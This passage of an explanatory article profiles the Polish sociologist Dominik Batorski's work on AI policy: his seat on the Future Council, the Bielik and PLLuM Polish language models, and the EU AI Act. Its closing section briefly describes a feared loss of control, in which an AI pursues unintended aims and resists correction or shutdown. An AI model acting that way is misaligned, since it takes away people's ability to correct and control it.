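The two figures do not conflict, because they count different things. The first counts people working in the 20 "most exposed" occupations, a list that would have 20 entries even if AI could do very little. The NASK figure is not limited to a set number of occupations, but it includes jobs with only slight exposure.

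Neither figure is a forecast of job losses, because a lawyer who can draft contracts with AI counts as exposed whether her firm responds by taking on more clients or by hiring fewer trainees. In the Polish Economic Institute's report, 33.4% of Polish respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the number of jobs, and 25.8% expected a positive one.

### Education

Batorski does not appear to have published his views on ChatGPT in schools and universities, including on cheating, assessment or the skills pupils need. The book's advice on skills is for working professionals. He and his co-editors want evaluators to keep their training in research methods and also learn to review what AI produces. Szut and Ledzion suggest writing down on a blank page what the answer should achieve, and deciding how to verify it, before opening the chatbot.

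This is good advice for evaluators, who already know what a sound sample or a plausible result looks like. Students often turn to a chatbot because they do not know the subject, so they are much less able to check the answer. Teachers would still have to work out how much students need to learn without the tool before they can use it well.

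## Government advice, AI regulation and Polish language models

Batorski has advised Polish ministries since at least 2011, under governments led by both of the country's main parties. ICM UW lists him on the IT council at the Ministry of Administration and Digitization from 2011 to 2013 and on the digitalization council at the Ministry of Digital Affairs in 2016 and 2017. According to Polish Science, he also worked on the National Broadband Plan and its updates and on a strategy for developing social capital in Poland until 2020.

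Some of his later posts are more closely related to AI. He sat on NASK's scientific council in 2023 and 2024, while NASK was helping to build a Polish language model. Since 2021 he has been the national focal point (country contact) for IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia under the auspices of UNESCO. In 2024 he joined the council of the Polish Economic Institute, a state think tank. Sitting on these councils does not mean he wrote the institutions' reports.

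Neither ICM UW nor Polish Science connects Batorski with a Polish AI strategy. The government's AI policy dates from 2020, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced an updated version, running to 2030, in late 2025. The draft was on the government's list of planned work by 10 April 2026 and the ministry was still asking for comments, according to the minutes of a digitalization council meeting that Batorski did not attend (Rada ds. Cyfryzacji, *Protokół z VI posiedzenia Rady do Spraw Cyfryzacji VI kadencji*, 2026).

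### The Future Council

Batorski's most prominent advisory post is his seat on the Future Council (Rada Przyszłości). Prime Minister Donald Tusk announced the council on 10 February 2026 and established it by an order of 31 March. Andrzej Domański, the minister of finance and economy, chairs it, and Batorski is one of 18 other members. According to gov.pl's *Future Council* (2026), these members include the heads of the payments company Klarna, the AI voice company ElevenLabs and the defence group WB, as well as an astronaut and several academics. Batorski is the only member the government describes as a sociologist.

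The order, Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie nr 26 Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie Rady Przyszłości* (2026), gives the Council seven tasks:

1. Develop a plan for universities and research institutes to produce more high-quality intellectual property.
2. Propose ways, including new laws, to shorten the path from research to commercial products that can grow.
3. Identify what stops people from testing and introducing innovations.
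4. Propose better uses of public money to draw private capital and Polish know-how into national programmes and technology companies.
5. Propose changes that would help to attract talented scientists, expand infrastructure and release data safely for research and business.
6. Propose ways to link start-ups, investors, universities, research institutes and established companies.
7. Propose changes to public procurement that would create demand for innovation.

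None of the seven tasks mentions AI by name. The fifth is closest to Batorski's own work, which combines surveys with data from platforms and public offices, but the order does not assign tasks to individual members.

The Council must meet in person at least once a quarter. It decides by agreeing on a common position, with at least half of its 19 members, or ten, present. Domański calls the meetings, sets the agenda and can commission studies. Members are unpaid. Government bodies must give the Council the information it needs, but Tusk does not have to follow its advice or reply to it.

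Because the members do not vote, outsiders cannot tell from a recommendation whether Batorski proposed it, supported it or went along with it. The order has no rules on conflicts of interest, although several members run companies that could sell to the state and the Council's tasks include procurement. Batorski's post at Sotrender, which sells data and research to public bodies, raises the same concern on a smaller scale.

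In July 2026 the Council adopted its first five recommendations, on technological sovereignty, funding for research and innovation, the growth of technology companies and the protection of minors online. The development ministry presented them as expert proposals for further analysis and for discussion with other ministries, according to Nauka w Polsce's *MRiT* (2026). After a meeting on 16 September, Domański said the government would examine recommendations on sovereignty, data management and the financial market in the coming months, according to Bankier.pl's *Rada Przyszłości stawia na AI i kosmos. Znamy pomysły eksperckiego superzespołu* (2026).

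There seems to be no public record of what Batorski contributed. Domański spoke to the press after the September meeting. He said in Rzeczpospolita's *Polska regionalnym liderem w AI. Tak zapowiada minister* (2026) that Europe was falling behind in AI and that Poland should invest in data centres so that it could export AI services instead of importing them. These are the minister's goals, and only Batorski's membership connects him to them.

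The Council's advice may now have more influence. In November Domański became deputy prime minister for the economy, according to Interia Biznes' *„W końcu jest ktoś od gospodarki”. Przedsiębiorcy komentują awans Domańskiego* (2026), and business owners hoped he would coordinate policy across the government. The same month, Tusk announced an AI summit in Warsaw for early 2027, aimed at European technological sovereignty.

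### Technological sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to build or control the technology it depends on. A country can control technology it did not build. For example, if a Polish office runs a foreign model on its own server, no foreign company can read its files or switch the model off.

Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny (2026), the think tank whose council Batorski joined in 2024, would replace the word "sovereignty" with "technological autonomy", meaning a political community's ability to make and carry out its own decisions about technology, in line with its own goals. On this view the state should first map what it depends on, and then decide which dependencies to reduce. Poland's chamber of IT and telecommunications companies also warned against trying to make everything at home, but it still called for sovereignty in AI, in a position paper by Krzemińska and Stokalski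 (2026), *Jak zbudować strategiczną suwerenność technologiczną w obszarze AI unikając autarkii*. Batorski was not an author of either text.

In June 2026 the government was also working on a sovereignty test for technology the state buys, to limit its dependence on very large suppliers. Polish companies supported the idea, but experts had reservations, according to Bankier.pl's *Koniec z monopolem gigantów* (2026). Konopczyński (2026), in *Suwerenne AI po polsku*, described similar plans in the EU, where procurement rules could give more weight to the country of production, a system's resilience and control over data. He thought public contracts could drive European innovation. They could also leave offices paying more for worse software, so a test of whether an office can switch suppliers would be safer than one based on where the supplier is from.

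### Bielik and PLLuM

Poland has two well-known families of large language models, one of which is Bielik. SpeakLeash, a volunteer community that had been collecting a large set of Polish texts, released the first Bielik model in April 2024, according to Open Future's *AI Speaks Polish* (2024). SpeakLeash developed later versions with Cyfronet, a supercomputing centre in Kraków. Sebastian Kondracki, one of Bielik's creators, sits on the Future Council with Batorski.

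A consortium of public research institutions built the PLLuM language models for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and NASK took over as leader when the first models came out in February 2025, according to NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025). Those models had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A newer PLLuM family, meant for offices, companies and individuals, comes in four sizes under open licences. It can draft more than 20 types of official document and simplify legal language, according to IS PAN's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*.

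According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the PLLuM teams took Llama, from an American company, and Mistral, from a French one, and continued training them on Polish texts. Bielik 11B v2 was also built from a Mistral model. This approach costs far less than training from scratch because the existing model already contains a great deal of knowledge about language and the world, and the extra training mostly improves its Polish.

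It also weakens some of the claims for PLLuM. Official slides on gov.pl list "no dependence on foreign suppliers" among its main features. Running the model does not depend on them, since Meta and Mistral cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded, but improving it could, because the next Polish version may need a better foreign model to start from. NASK emphasised that the consortium had respected copyright in its training data, but the consortium did not control which texts Meta and Mistral had used earlier.

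Both projects were active in 2026. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists Bielik papers from February to April on filters for harmful content, a compressed model with 7 billion parameters, and a better way of splitting Polish text into tokens. A system designed mainly for English tends to break Polish words into more tokens. If it uses three tokens where a Polish system uses two, the same document takes 50% more tokens and costs more to process. The draft AI policy sets a target of piloting PLLuM in at least 1,000 public bodies, with priority for health care and the courts.

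#### Should the state pay?

The strongest reason to fund Polish models is control over sensitive work. A court or hospital may be unable to send its files to a foreign company, but it could process them with a model on its own server. The University of Lodz's *PLLuM, or AI in Polish* (2025) makes a wider security argument, comparing national AI to domestic food production and to the electricity and internet connections that Ukraine has struggled to protect. Foreign companies may also neglect Polish law and official language because Poland is a small market for them.

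The cost so far has been modest. The ministry's 2024 grant for PLLuM was about 14.5 million złoty, which would cover cloud licences for about 5,000 officials for three years at the price PARP considered. If 1,000 public bodies use PLLuM, the grant comes to 14,500 złoty per body, although each would also have to pay for hardware and staff.

But an office can have control without a Polish model. PARP's in-house assistant, for example, used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. PLLuM therefore has to be better than the best open foreign model at the work Polish offices do, not just safer than a foreign chatbot. The target of 1,000 pilots can't show whether it is better, because it counts offices that try PLLuM, however badly it performs. Interviews with the people involved can't show this either. *Entrepreneurial strategies for national large language models* (Sułkowski and Ulatowska, 2025)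 used such interviews, along with documents, to compare how the two projects developed.

A direct test would be cheap by comparison. Officials could give PLLuM, Bielik and several foreign models the same few hundred real tasks, such as explaining a tax decision in plain Polish, and have specialists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Until somebody publishes such results, there is a stronger case for funding Polish texts and tests than for funding ever larger Polish models. Texts and tests remain useful whichever model performs best, and the Bielik and PLLuM teams already collect data together.

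Batorski does not seem to have stated a view on Bielik, PLLuM or technological sovereignty.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. Poland's data protection office (UODO) explained in *Dlaczego musimy uregulować korzystanie ze sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) that the law is meant to address dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights. The act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants, if the developer manages the risks, checks the quality of the data, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. Most other uses face few duties or none.

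Two parts of the law concern problems that Batorski has studied. The law classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, and it generally requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. The disclosure rule should help with parties and companies that have a reputation to protect. It will do little about an anonymous page like the one that targeted Trzaskowski's supporters in 2018, because whoever runs such a page is already hiding their identity.

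The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the full requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products. The digitalization council heard in April 2026 that these requirements would apply from August 2026, but that date may have been superseded.

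Each country also has to decide who enforces the law. On 11 June 2026 the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, passed the *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), an act on the supervision of AI systems and general-purpose models, and sent it to the Senate.

Batorski seems to have made no public statement on the AI Act. His writing about rules is narrower. His recommendations with Izdebski dealt with political campaigns on social media, and the PARP book's call for trials before standards was about how evaluators should work, not what the law should require of developers.

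According to Rada ds. Cyfryzacji, Poland's planned "AI sandbox" would give public offices and smaller companies a technical environment for testing their systems and help with complying with the AI Act. An office could, for example, check whether its assistant invents regulations before citizens rely on it.

### Severe AI risk

Some researchers fear a loss of human control, in which an advanced AI system pursues aims that people did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. ICM UW's list of Batorski's selected publications includes nothing on this subject, and he does not seem to have taken a public position on how likely this is or what governments should do about it.

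Domański told reporters in September that members of the Future Council had discussed "safeguards" for the development of AI, according to Rzeczpospolita. The word could cover anything from limits on the most powerful models to filters that protect children. He also called for Europe to speed up in the same remarks.
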